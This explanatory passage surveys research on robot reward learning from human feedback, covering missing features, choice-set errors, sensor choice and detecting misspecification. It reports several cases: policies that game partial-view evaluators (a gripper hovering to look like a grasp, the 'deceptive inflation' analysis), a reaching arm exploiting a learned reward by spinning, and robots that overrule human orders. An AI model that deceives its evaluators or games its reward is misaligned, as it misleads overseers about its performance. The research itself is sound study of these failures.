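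Adding the missing feature, distance from the laptop, changes this calculation. Suppose each correction also moves the path from 0.1 m to 0.5 m from the laptop. A weight of 2.5 per metre of distance, with no weight on height, raises the score by 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, the same as a weight of +5 on height. For a robot with both features, the two explanations would fit equally well, and no number of corrections in the first room would show which was right. This robot is rightly less confident than the one with the shorter list, but it can learn which explanation is better in the room with the shelf. There, a correction that lowers the arm by 0.2 m and takes it 0.4 m further from the laptop favours the distance explanation by a factor of e. Ten such corrections favour that explanation by 22,000 to 1.

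Varied data also keep the robot without a distance feature from concluding that higher is better, but they don't teach it about the laptop. After ten upward corrections in the first room and ten downward ones in the second, the evidence for +5 and −5 cancels out. A weight of zero now fits best, by about 11 to 1 over either. The robot correctly learns that height doesn't matter to the person, so it goes back to taking the shortest path, and its model treats all twenty corrections as random pushes.

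### How far the learned behaviour can fall short

The two coffee paths are a special case of a problem that Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) analysed in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. In their model, an expert's reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner sees only some of those features or some combinations of them. Two policies can then score the same whatever weights the learner uses, but earn very different true rewards.

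Their simplest example is a corridor of five cells, with rewards that rise from −1 at the left end to +1 at the right. The learner starts in a random cell and has a single feature, which records whether it is in the middle cell. The expert walks to the right end and then steps back and forth between the last two cells. A learner that walks to the left end and does the same there visits the middle cell as often as the expert, so it matches the expert's feature total even though it behaves as badly as possible.

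A teacher who knew the learner's limits could get a safer result by giving an imperfect demonstration. If the teacher walks to the middle and then alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner may still copy the mirror image, but doing so now does much less harm. But few people who teach a household robot will know its feature list, and fewer will think of demonstrating something they don't want.

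Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call the teaching risk. They first scale the expert's true weights, w*, so that the vector has length 1. The teaching risk is

ρ = max w*·v

where v ranges over all changes in the true features, of length at most 1, that leave what the learner sees unchanged. If the learner simply lacks some of the features, ρ is the length of the part of w* that belongs to them. For a person whose scaled weights are −0.6 on path length, 0 on height and 0.8 on distance from the laptop, a robot that sees only length and height has a teaching risk of 0.8.

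If the robot matches the expert's totals on the features it can see, their true returns differ by at most ρ times the distance between their full lists of feature totals. A missing feature with no weight in the true reward adds nothing to ρ and doesn't affect the true return. When ρ is above zero, the largest possible difference in true returns depends on how much the robot's behaviour can vary in the missing features while still matching the expert on the visible ones.

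Learners often do better than the bound guarantees. Haug and colleagues tested the bound in a 20-by-20 grid with 100 true features, using learners that saw random combinations of them. Performance varied less from one learner to another as the teaching risk fell, but many learners did well even when the risk was fairly high. This was more common when later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones, since a learner could then do well by knowing about one distant reward. A learner with a high teaching risk may therefore still behave well, but good demonstrations don't guarantee it.

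### Orders that no weights can explain

People can also tell a robot directly what to do. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order, updates its estimate of the person's weights, and takes the action that scores best under the new estimate. That action may not be the one the person ordered. The argument for letting the robot disobey is that people make mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind has an expected reward at least as high as that of a robot that always obeys.

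The argument depends on the features. Their first lemma establishes that such a robot can follow an order only if some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one available. They give an example with two features and three actions:

| Action | Features | Reward under weights θ₁ and θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−1, −1) | −(θ₁ + θ₂) |
| Middle | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Third | (1, 1) | θ₁ + θ₂ |

If θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, the third action is best, and if it is negative, the first is best. If it is zero, all three tie. No weights make the middle action better than both others, so a robot acting on its estimate will follow an order to take it only if it happens to break a tie that way, however many times the order is repeated.

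The coffee robot could face the same situation. Suppose it can carry the cup low, at a middle height or high, and height is its only feature. Someone with one laptop on the desk and another on a shelf above it wants the middle height. A positive weight on height favours the high path and a negative weight favours the low one. The robot would need a new feature, such as distance from the nearest laptop, to favour the middle path.

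Milli and colleagues simulated many orders, with 10 actions and 10 features that the person cared about. They drew the person's weights at random for each run and the features of each action at random for each step. The simulated person was noisily rational with β = 2. (They divide by β instead of multiplying by it, so a higher value means a noisier person.) The robot used the weights that made the orders so far most probable.

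Robots with missing features obeyed less often than a robot with the right ten features, and they could earn less reward than a robot that obeyed blindly. Extra, irrelevant features did far less harm. Robots with extra features obeyed more often than the robot with the right ten, still earned more reward than they would have by obeying blindly, and eventually gained as much from their independence as the robot with the right ten.

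The robot did poorly because the person's orders reflected all ten features, but the robot considered fewer when it overruled them. Blind obedience did better because it let the person's knowledge of the missing features affect the outcome. Misattribution doesn't explain the poor results, because each feature in the simulation varied independently of the others, so the missing features mostly added noise to what the robot learned about the rest. In a real room, where a push away from the laptop also tends to lift the arm, misattribution would add to the harm.

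Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. The advice is sound, but it conflicts with the need to learn from little data, and their simulation favors extra features by making them independent of everything else. Merker and colleagues note that irrelevant features can pick up weight from chance correlations in a person's demonstrations. In their simulations, pushing the weights on such features towards zero before asking questions improved the learned reward. Still, suitable feedback can reduce the weight on an unnecessary feature to zero, but it can't give a weight to a missing feature.

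### Wrong assumptions about the person

A missing feature is one of several mistakes a designer can make about the person giving feedback, and some of the others are harmless. Milli and colleagues show that getting β wrong makes no difference to the actions of the robot in their simulation. It multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. (The robot that would be best under a correct model lacks this protection, because it also relies on prior beliefs about the weights.)

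Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed more generally which mistakes IRL can tolerate. They assume unlimited data and place no restriction on the reward, so nothing is missing from the hypothesis space. For the standard noisily rational model, they too find that a wrong β does no harm. But if the designer is wrong about the discount factor or about how actions affect the world, the learned reward can be very wrong. They prove that however small the mistake, no one can guarantee an error below 0.5 on their scale for the difference between two rewards, which runs from 0 to 1.

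Later feedback can fail to correct a missing feature because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose the designer believes that a fast movement spills the coffee 1% of the time. A reward of +99 for a spill and −1 for no spill then averages zero, so the designer would behave the same way with this reward as with none. If the true chance of a spill is 2%, the same reward averages +1 for each fast movement, and a robot that maximises it will move fast. Potential-based shaping has a similar weakness because it leaves the best policies unchanged only if the designer uses the right discount factor. With a factor of 0.98 in place of 0.99, a state with a potential of 1,000 yields a leftover reward of 10 every time the robot enters it.

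Skalse and Abate also prove that a reward IRL learns in one environment is not guaranteed to work in another where actions have different effects, even if the designer made no mistakes. These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward can fit the behaviour perfectly, but a particular algorithm may never choose that reward.

Considering fewer candidate rewards can avoid some of these failures. For instance, the failure in the spill example doesn't arise if the reward can't depend on the outcome of a movement. A short feature list also narrows the candidates. But Skalse and Abate warn that such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them, and the true reward doesn't satisfy a restriction to a feature list that is missing one of its features.

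### Misjudging what the person could have done

To learn from a choice, the robot also needs to know what the alternatives were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

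The same mistake can mislead a coffee robot even if its list includes distance from the laptop. Suppose the person can push the arm upwards from their seat but can't reach far enough to push it sideways. If the robot assumes they could have pushed it sideways, to a path further from the laptop, it will take the upward push as evidence that they care more about height than about distance.

Freedman and colleagues tested five versions of this error in small grid worlds containing lava, where a simulated person demonstrated the best path among the options they had. The robot learned how much the person minded lava and long paths. The table gives the average regret, the return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the mistake helped.

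| Options the robot assumed | Who had the best option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Both | 0.04 |
| All of the person's, plus others | Both | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's, plus others | Both | −0.001 |
| All of the person's, plus others | Only the robot's list | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's, plus others | Only the robot's list | 2.059 |

The first two rows are opposite cases. Freedman and colleagues prove that their errors cancel out on average when the person would give the same demonstration from either set of options and each set is equally likely to be the robot's or the person's. In the last row, the person's demonstration can be the worst option on the robot's list. In one such case, the person had only bad paths to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the worse path and included shorter ones with less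 lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long paths, when the person disliked both.

The average regret of 2.059 comes from only 24 trials and was raised substantially by a few very high values, the largest of which was 24.7. The median regret was zero for every version of the error, so the mistake often made the robot's choices no worse. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of the options at random instead of modelling what real people overlook. When they did model a realistic bias, in which a person considered only paths that end at the goal, the regret was 0.666.

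They suggest that designers assume a large set of options, since this makes the most harmful case less likely. But the assumption still isn't safe. The robot in the peanut example went wrong by assuming that the shopper had considered more options than they had.

### What feedback can still correct

The equal-features proof doesn't cover wrong weights on features the robot already has. Merker and colleagues tested this case in two simulated tasks. In one, carrying coffee, the features that mattered were distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations but neglected one or two of the features that mattered. The robot then discarded what the demonstrations implied about the neglected features and asked the teacher to choose between trajectories that differed in them. After five questions, the learned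 reward performed 13% better on average than one learned with a standard method of choosing questions.

In a study with 12 volunteers, this method also improved the learned reward, as did telling people which feature to focus on. The improvement depends on having the right features to ask about, and Merker and colleagues assume the robot starts with a suitable set. They made the same assumption in an earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where they called the choice of features critical to which rewards a robot can learn.

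A missing feature may also do no harm if another feature stands in for it. While every laptop stays on a desk, a robot whose reward favors height will keep coffee away from laptops, and an engineer could reasonably accept that for a robot that works only in one office. This works only as long as height and distance from laptops stay correlated. Engineers can't tell from the office feedback when that will change, because both features predict the same corrections there.

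The proof also assumes that the feature set stays fixed while the robot learns. Haug and colleagues let the teacher add features as well as give demonstrations. For a machine, adding a feature could mean installing a sensor if none of its existing ones records what is missing. At each round, their algorithm adds whichever available feature reduces the teaching risk most. In grids with a few valuable cells and a few obstacles, it usually began with the features for the valuable cells. Learners given features this way did consistently better than learners given features at random.

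For the coffee robot, adding distance from the laptop as a feature is enough to make the original comparison useful. With a weight of +2.5 on distance, the robot predicts a 0.73 probability that the person will choose the far path. With a weight of −2.5, it predicts 0.27. The person's answer, which previously taught the robot nothing, now multiplies the odds between those two weights by e.

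## What does the choice of observations decide?

Including distance from the laptop in the coffee robot's reward works only if some measurement reveals where the laptop is. Suppose the arm has joint sensors but no camera. The readings are the same whether the laptop is on the left or right of the desk, so the policy moves the arm the same way in both cases. A good reward could at most teach the policy a compromise, such as a route that is tolerable wherever the laptop is. If a learned reward also receives only the joint readings, more feedback can't help it distinguish the two cases, just as feedback can't help it distinguish trajectories whose features are equal. The robot needs a camera, or someone has to tell it where the laptop is.

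Sensors can sometimes indicate something they don't measure directly. Torque sensors don't measure how full a cup is, but a full cup weighs more, so a policy that uses them can learn to carry full cups more carefully.

When no other input supplies the missing information, a robot can perform much worse. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) describes a robot with cameras on its head and wrists. In one task, its arms worked for part of the time in front of a chair that the wrist cameras couldn't see. A policy using only the wrist cameras achieved 20% task progress, compared with 82.5% for one that also received the head camera's images.

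### Three observers

When a system learns from people, the policy, the reward calculation and the person giving feedback may each have different information about the same scene.

| Who or what lacks a variable | What follows | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | It acts the same way whatever the variable's value | A sensor, or another input that implies the variable |
| The reward calculation | Trajectories that differ only in that variable score the same | A sensor or other measurement during training |
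| The person giving feedback | Their judgements depend on what they guess about the variable | A better view |

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that hiding a variable from a policy can matter much more when the reward also lacks it. In a simulated feeding task, an arm had to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, but its policy received no information about the food. When trained on the simulator's true reward, the policy still succeeded 99% of the time because the reward calculation took the food into account. When trained on a reward learned from preferences, which also had no information about the food, it succeeded only 4% of the time. The arm brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. When the food was among the inputs, success with a learned reward was 97%.

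A designer can therefore sometimes leave a sensor off the finished robot if it was available in the laboratory to compute the reward. This doesn't work for a robot that keeps learning in people's homes, because its reward can be computed only from its own sensors.

The observation space also limits which values can become features. In Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill's *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), language models discuss a task and propose features for its reward. They also determine which objectives the observation space can measure. If a robot had no microphone or other way to estimate its noise, quietness would be excluded at this step, however many people wanted it.

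### When people judge from a partial view

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that learned rewards from people's choices between short video clips. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. More comparisons of the original clips would have rewarded the same behavior.

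*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of failure mathematically. In its model, the policy has access to the full state, but the person sees only part of it. The person judges each trajectory by the return they expect, given what they believe happened. The standard method treats these judgements as if the person had seen everything, so it learns how good a trajectory looks to the person.

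A made-up example shows how this can lead the gripper to hover instead of grasp. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and everything else 0. An attempt succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the object visibly falls. Hovering in front of the object looks exactly like a successful grasp. A person who sees either one is 80% sure that the gripper holds the object, so they value it at 0.8. The average learned return is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for an attempt and 0.8 for hovering, so training favours hovering, although the true returns are 0.7 and 0.

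Lang and colleagues define two errors for each trajectory. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. They compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is best. If the one that looks best has a higher average overestimation error, they call this deceptive inflation, though the term doesn't imply that the robot intends to deceive. Hovering is an example because it raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 0.8. If the policy that looks best reduces underestimation but lowers the true return, they call this overjustification. An arm would do this if it turned every object in front of the camera to show its firm grip, and so moved fewer objects.

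They prove that at least one of these problems must occur when observations are deterministic and the two policies differ in both true and apparent return. For any policy, the apparent return minus the true return equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Moving from the policy that is best to the one that looks best raises the apparent return and lowers the true one, so the difference between them increases. That requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

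Modeling what the person believes helps the learning system, but it may not be enough. Suppose the system knows that the person is 80% sure of a grasp. Values of 1 for grasping and 0 for hovering give the picture an expected value of 0.8, but so do values of 0 for grasping and 4 for hovering. Both explanations predict the same answer to every comparison, but under the second, hovering is best. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot rule out any difference in returns that cancels out under the person's beliefs. In some problems no such difference exists, so feedback determines the returns up to a constant, and small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small errors in what the system learns.

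The researchers tested the remedy on four small simulated problems about installing software, where the standard method had failed every time. Modelling the person's beliefs produced the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because their theory did not determine the result. The system also knew the simulated person's beliefs exactly, which no designer can expect with a real viewer. White lines were a simpler solution for the gripper.

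### Why extra inputs can do harm

Adding sensors to avoid missing inputs can also cause trouble, because a policy that imitates an expert can get worse when it receives more information, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Their opening example is a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking rather than its cause.

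This rule can be very accurate in training. Suppose that in 10,000 video frames the driver brakes ten times, for 20 frames each time. "Brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, which makes 20 errors, or 99.8% accuracy. On the road, however, the light comes on only if the network brakes. Since the network brakes only if the light is already on, it never starts braking.

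De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of imitators in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, they printed the action on the screen as a symbol. Imitators given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or never caught up. In Pong, imitators that saw the symbol predicted the expert's moves better than those that didn't, but played worse.

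The same pattern appeared in a 2019 driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, whose results de Haan and colleagues reproduce. In the game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than a policy without them. But when it drove, it covered about half as much distance as the other policy (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, though both figures varied widely).

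De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then trying different subsets in the environment and keeping the inputs that go with high returns. In the two control tasks, this closed most of the gap within tens of trial runs. But the return must measure what people care about, because an input that doesn't affect the return will look dispensable. Later work has looked for other ways to identify harmful inputs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on imitators that repeat the previous action, *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze to guide the imitator, and *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to mark irrelevant inputs.

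Rewards learned from preferences can also come to depend on the wrong variable. In their main experiment, Tien and colleagues trained reward networks on 52,326 simulated comparisons, with inputs that contained everything the true reward depended on. They tested each network on new comparisons, then used it to train a policy.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
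|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

(The feeding result is separate from the comparison with hidden food, where a learned reward with full information did better.)

The reaching arm folded itself up and spun. In the training data, fast joint movement coincided slightly more often with high rewards, so the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning produced far higher speeds than the training data contained, so even that small weight was enough to give it a high reward. Under the learned reward, the spinning policy averaged 45.0, while a policy trained on the true reward averaged 3.4. The arm's behaviour improved drastically when the researchers removed the joint angles and speeds from the inputs, since neither affects the true reward. Performance fell almost in proportion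 to the number of irrelevant inputs they left in.

The extra features in Milli and colleagues' simulations did little harm, but they varied independently of the relevant features. In the reaching task, by contrast, irrelevant inputs were correlated with good behaviour in the training data, and that correlation disappeared once a policy optimised the reward.

Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, because a relevant input caused the problem. That input gave the spoon's position relative to the mouth as a signed number, positive in front and negative behind. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, so a lower number always looked better, and the arm learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. For scratching, more data, a larger network and fewer inputs all failed to solve the problem, but adding one hand-designed input that recorded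 whether the robot had scratched the itch did help. The network already had all the measurements it needed to work this out, but it didn't learn to combine them. This is a good argument for hand-chosen features, because a designer who knows what matters can supply a variable that the learner would otherwise miss.

### What happens on real robots

Extra inputs also cause problems for physical robots. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to put a pen in a holder, using only demonstrations on a table 80 cm high. A policy that received camera images and the arm's own position succeeded in all 30 trials at that height, but in none at 72 or 90 cm. Without the position input, it succeeded in all 30 trials at 72 cm and 17 at 90 cm, and wider wrist cameras raised the result at 90 cm to 29. The position input had allowed the policy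 to memorise the training movements instead of using the images to find the pen. The overhead camera caused a similar problem. On a table 100 cm high, the policy always failed with that camera and always succeeded without it.

The finding held only when the policy's actions were movements relative to the gripper's current position. The researchers also warn that a policy relying on vision alone may need more training if the background changes.

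The amount of training data matters too. *Active Stereo-Camera Outperforms Multi-Sensor Setup in ACT Imitation Learning for Humanoid Manipulation* (Kühn, Schappler and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 sensor combinations on a humanoid robot. The researchers recorded one set of demonstrations with all the sensors running and hid different sensors during training, so differences in the human teacher's skill couldn't affect the comparison. On a can-sorting task with 20 demonstrations, a movable stereo camera alone scored 94.4%. Adding fingertip pressure sensors lowered the score to 67.3%, though this comes from only four trials. Yet the best combination, at 97.6%, included both pressure sensors and wrist cameras. The researchers suspect that 20 demonstrations covered too few variations in grip for the policy to interpret pressure by itself.

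An extra camera can help one task and hurt another. In *Spatially Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), adding a wrist camera raised success by 12 points on inserting an object by hand and lowered it by 15 on picking and placing one, while the average over six tasks barely changed, from 82.5% to 83.4%. Duan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views*, added a head camera to a robot whose wide-angle wrist cameras already covered the workspace, and its average quality score over three tasks fell from 70.4 to 64.7. Cropping the head image to the relevant area gave more consistent benefits, which suggests that much of the harm came from irrelevant background.

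A better training method may keep the sensor and avoid the harm. In *Pixel-UMI*, simply adding the head camera made one task worse than using the wrist cameras alone. With a further component, the full set of cameras gave the best average, 91.8%. Under that component, the policy's attention to the head camera fell when the head was furthest out of position. *Many Senses, One World* (2026) likewise found that touch, force and sound raised average success, though not on every task.

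For walking robots, the evidence comes mainly from simulation. *Observation Space Matters* (Kim and Ha, 2020) found that adding body height and speed to raw sensor readings made learning faster, foot-contact signals made little difference, and horizontal position slowed learning markedly. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) ranked nine kinds of input to a four-legged robot by how strongly each affected its actions. Policies with at most four of them (joint positions, body orientation, and the body's linear and angular velocity) achieved 94% to 99% of the score of policies with all nine, partly because the researchers also started their training from better chosen poses. With only the other five inputs, a trotting robot reached 12% of the full policy's forward speed.

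Foot contact ranked low in that study, but in *CPG-RL* (2022) it was the only feedback from the environment that a simple walking controller needed. That controller had built-in oscillators to coordinate the legs. The inputs a robot needs depend on what the rest of the controller supplies.

The ranking of observations also depends on what the researchers score. Yu and colleagues judged trotting by speed, heading, body height, orientation and joint torque. None of these directly measures how hard the feet hit the floor, which might matter a great deal to someone in the flat below. An engineer who relied on the ranking and left out foot sensors to save money would lose the easiest way to measure the noise and check a neighbour's complaints.

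### Leaving inputs out on purpose

Designers often leave out measurements they could have used. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) gave a four-legged robot's policy only some of the available sensor readings, because a compact set made it easier to transfer the policy from simulation to the real machine.

A designer may also omit an input to protect the people around the robot. A household robot without a microphone can't record conversations. A hospital delivery robot that receives no data on patients' ages can't look up someone's age before deciding whom to serve first. These choices give weight to privacy and equal treatment, but the robot without a microphone also can't hear someone call for help. Like leaving out the laptop, these omissions are value choices, but here the designer makes them knowingly.

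But removing a variable removes the information only if the remaining inputs don't reveal it. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the inputs that mattered most for recovering balance were correlated with all the others to some degree, which helps explain why the robot could manage without the rest. Because of the same redundancy, removing a variable can fail to protect privacy or prevent discrimination.

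Suppose half the patients in the hospital are over 70, and 80% of them walk slowly, compared with 20% of the younger patients. Then 80% of slow walkers are over 70. If the delivery robot learns to serve slow walkers last because they take longer, most of the older patients go to the back of the queue, even though the system never receives their ages. A public rule against using age as an input would not by itself prevent this.

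The designer could also remove walking speed, but the robot then couldn't wait for someone who needs more time. Treating everyone identically can also be unfair. A robot that can't detect a wheelchair may hold out a cup at standing height to someone sitting down.

Privacy and fairness also call for different tests. To test privacy, a designer checks what someone could work out from the robot's data, including any recordings it keeps. To test fairness, the designer measures how the robot's actions affect different groups, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. The designer could, for example, keep age out of the policy and the reward but give it to the people who test the robot.

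If the person giving feedback can see the patients and prefers deliveries that serve younger people first, a learned reward can encode that preference through walking speed, even when neither the reward nor the policy has age as an input. Showing that person an animation with anonymous figures would hide the patients' faces, but if the figures moved at the patients' real speeds, the person could still infer a good deal about their ages.

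## Can a robot notice a missing feature and learn it from people?

Bayes' rule only ranks the rewards a robot already has, so the robot needs a separate check to notice that none of them fits. Researchers have proposed several such checks since 2017. These can stop a robot from learning something false, but they don't identify the missing feature. Other methods let people supply that feature by moving the robot's arm or describing what they want.

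### Estimating confidence along with the weights

The standard model of people as noisily rational includes a number, β, for how closely a person follows the reward, and most methods fix it in advance. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues instead had the robot estimate β from people's corrections. Bobu and colleagues extended the method to full demonstrations in 2020.

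The robot keeps a probability for each combination of weights θ and confidence β, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the person's behaviour is close to the best possible under some set of weights, the probability moves to those weights with a high β. If the behaviour looks poor under every set of weights, the probability moves to values of β near zero, meaning the robot treats the person as acting almost at random. When β is exactly zero, every θ predicts the behaviour equally well, so the robot's belief about the weights doesn't change.

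β is meaningful only if all the weight vectors θ have the same length, because the model depends only on the product of β and θ. Doubling the weights and halving β leaves its predictions unchanged.

The researchers tried this on a seven-joint arm with 12 people, who guided it by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The software compared 19 weightings of these features at nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

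| What people demonstrated | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keeping the cup away from their own body | No | No clear weights, with low confidence |
| The same, with the person in a different place | No | From some demonstrations, "avoid the laptop" with high confidence; from others, no clear weights |
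| Keeping the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration; the right weights from all 12 together |

In the third case, some routes that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. The robot misread them, and the estimate of β didn't reveal the mistake. Other people took a direct route regardless of the laptop, and when the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, the robot's confidence was low again. The estimate of β can reveal a misreading only if the data include behaviour that the wrong explanation doesn't fit.

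The fourth case is closer to a false alarm. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole trajectory, so the ideal demonstration drops straight to the table and then moves along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them but scored poorly on this feature. Low confidence can therefore mean that the designer's formula for a feature doesn't match what people have in mind. Bobu and colleagues also note that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

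### Judging a push by its effort

The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections the researchers use a shortcut. The robot works out how the push changed its features, then looks for the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. It estimates β as

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions a push can have, and λ is a constant for how much people mind the effort. An efficient push gives a high β, and a wasteful one gives a low β.

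This can catch the mistake in the earlier example, where the person moved the arm 0.4 m away from the laptop and also lifted it by 0.2 m. Suppose effort is proportional to the distance moved. The squared effort of that push is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20, while a push straight up would have raised the arm just as far with a squared effort of 0.04. The difference is 0.16. Someone who cared about height might have pushed almost straight up, moving the arm only 0.05 m sideways. The difference would then be 0.0025, and the estimate of β would be 64 times as high.

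The effort of a push is useful because it contains information that the features leave out. A choice between two finished trajectories includes no equivalent measure. If the trajectories have equal features, β multiplies a difference of zero, so the robot learns nothing about β even from ten identical answers.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with a woman who pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the arm closer to the table. A robot with a fixed β therefore learns to approach the table. A robot that estimates β learns little from the push, because someone who wanted the arm nearer the table could have pushed it straight down with less effort.

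To decide how much to learn, the robot has to know which values of β are typical when a feature is missing. The researchers asked 12 people to push the arm once to change the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person. They then calculated what β would have been for robots with different feature lists. It was significantly higher when the list included what the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). From these data, the robot can estimate the probability, q, that a new push concerns a feature it has, and scale its update accordingly:

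new θ = θ + αq[Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)]

Here α is the step size. When q is 1, this is the ordinary update, which treats every push as meaningful, and when q is 0, the weights don't change.

Another 12 people tested the method in four tasks. In two tasks, the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each error, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers chose the desired behaviour in advance and showed it to the participants. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β came significantly closer to that behaviour than a robot with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two did about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning in the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding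 what they wanted.

These ratings fit what the method can do. A robot that correctly ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle. A robot that learns nothing from a push also goes back to its original path, so the woman who pushed the arm away from her body would find it coming back towards her. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask for clarification instead, which seems better whenever the person might be in the way.

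### Counting the orders a robot can explain

Letting a robot overrule orders can go badly when it is missing features, so Milli and colleagues designed a check for this. The robot estimates the feature weights that make its orders most probable. After a single order, the estimated weights favour the ordered action if any weights do. If the weights estimated from one order alone favour a different action, the robot's features can't explain the order.

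The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each, it estimates the weights from that order alone and records whether they favour the ordered action. If nearly all of these estimates do, the robot starts acting on its own estimates. Otherwise, it keeps obeying. In simulation, this check increased the reward earned by robots with missing features, and robots with a complete feature list did as well as before.

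The check is more likely to detect a missing feature when the robot has few features. A robot whose only feature is height, for example, can't explain an order for any height between the highest and the lowest. But with nine or more features, for each of ten actions there is some weighting that favours it, unless the actions' feature values happen to line up. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, which had ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot that lacked one feature would pass the check every time.

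The check is lenient because it lets the robot use different weights to explain each order. Estimating β from many demonstrations is stricter, since a single set of weights has to explain them all. But even this estimate becomes less sensitive as the hypothesis space grows. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method, because a rich enough set of rewards will nearly always contain one that fits a single demonstration. Larger and more varied datasets can help.

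### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot may also have grounds for caution before anyone gives it feedback. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the reward that the designer wrote. They treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, which is reliable only for the kind of environment the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in that environment:

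P(written reward | θ) ∝ exp(βθ·Φ)

Here θ is the list of true weights, and Φ is the robot's average feature totals when it optimises the written reward in the designer's environment. β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable values of θ from the written reward.

If the designer tested the coffee robot in a room without a laptop, the feature "closeness to a laptop" was zero on every trajectory. The feature's weight had no effect on how the robot behaved there, so the written reward is no evidence of what that weight should be. If the room had a laptop and the arm passed over it, the same reward suggests that the designer didn't mind.

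Being uncertain about a weight doesn't by itself make a robot careful. In the earlier choice between a straight route (length 1.0, closeness 0.8) and a detour (length 1.3, closeness 0.1), suppose the weight on length is −1 and the weight on closeness is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1.

| Weight on closeness | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| +1 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
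| Average | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Worst case | −1.8 | −1.4 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the straight route, just as it would if it were sure that laptops didn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the trajectory whose worst-case reward is highest, which is the detour.

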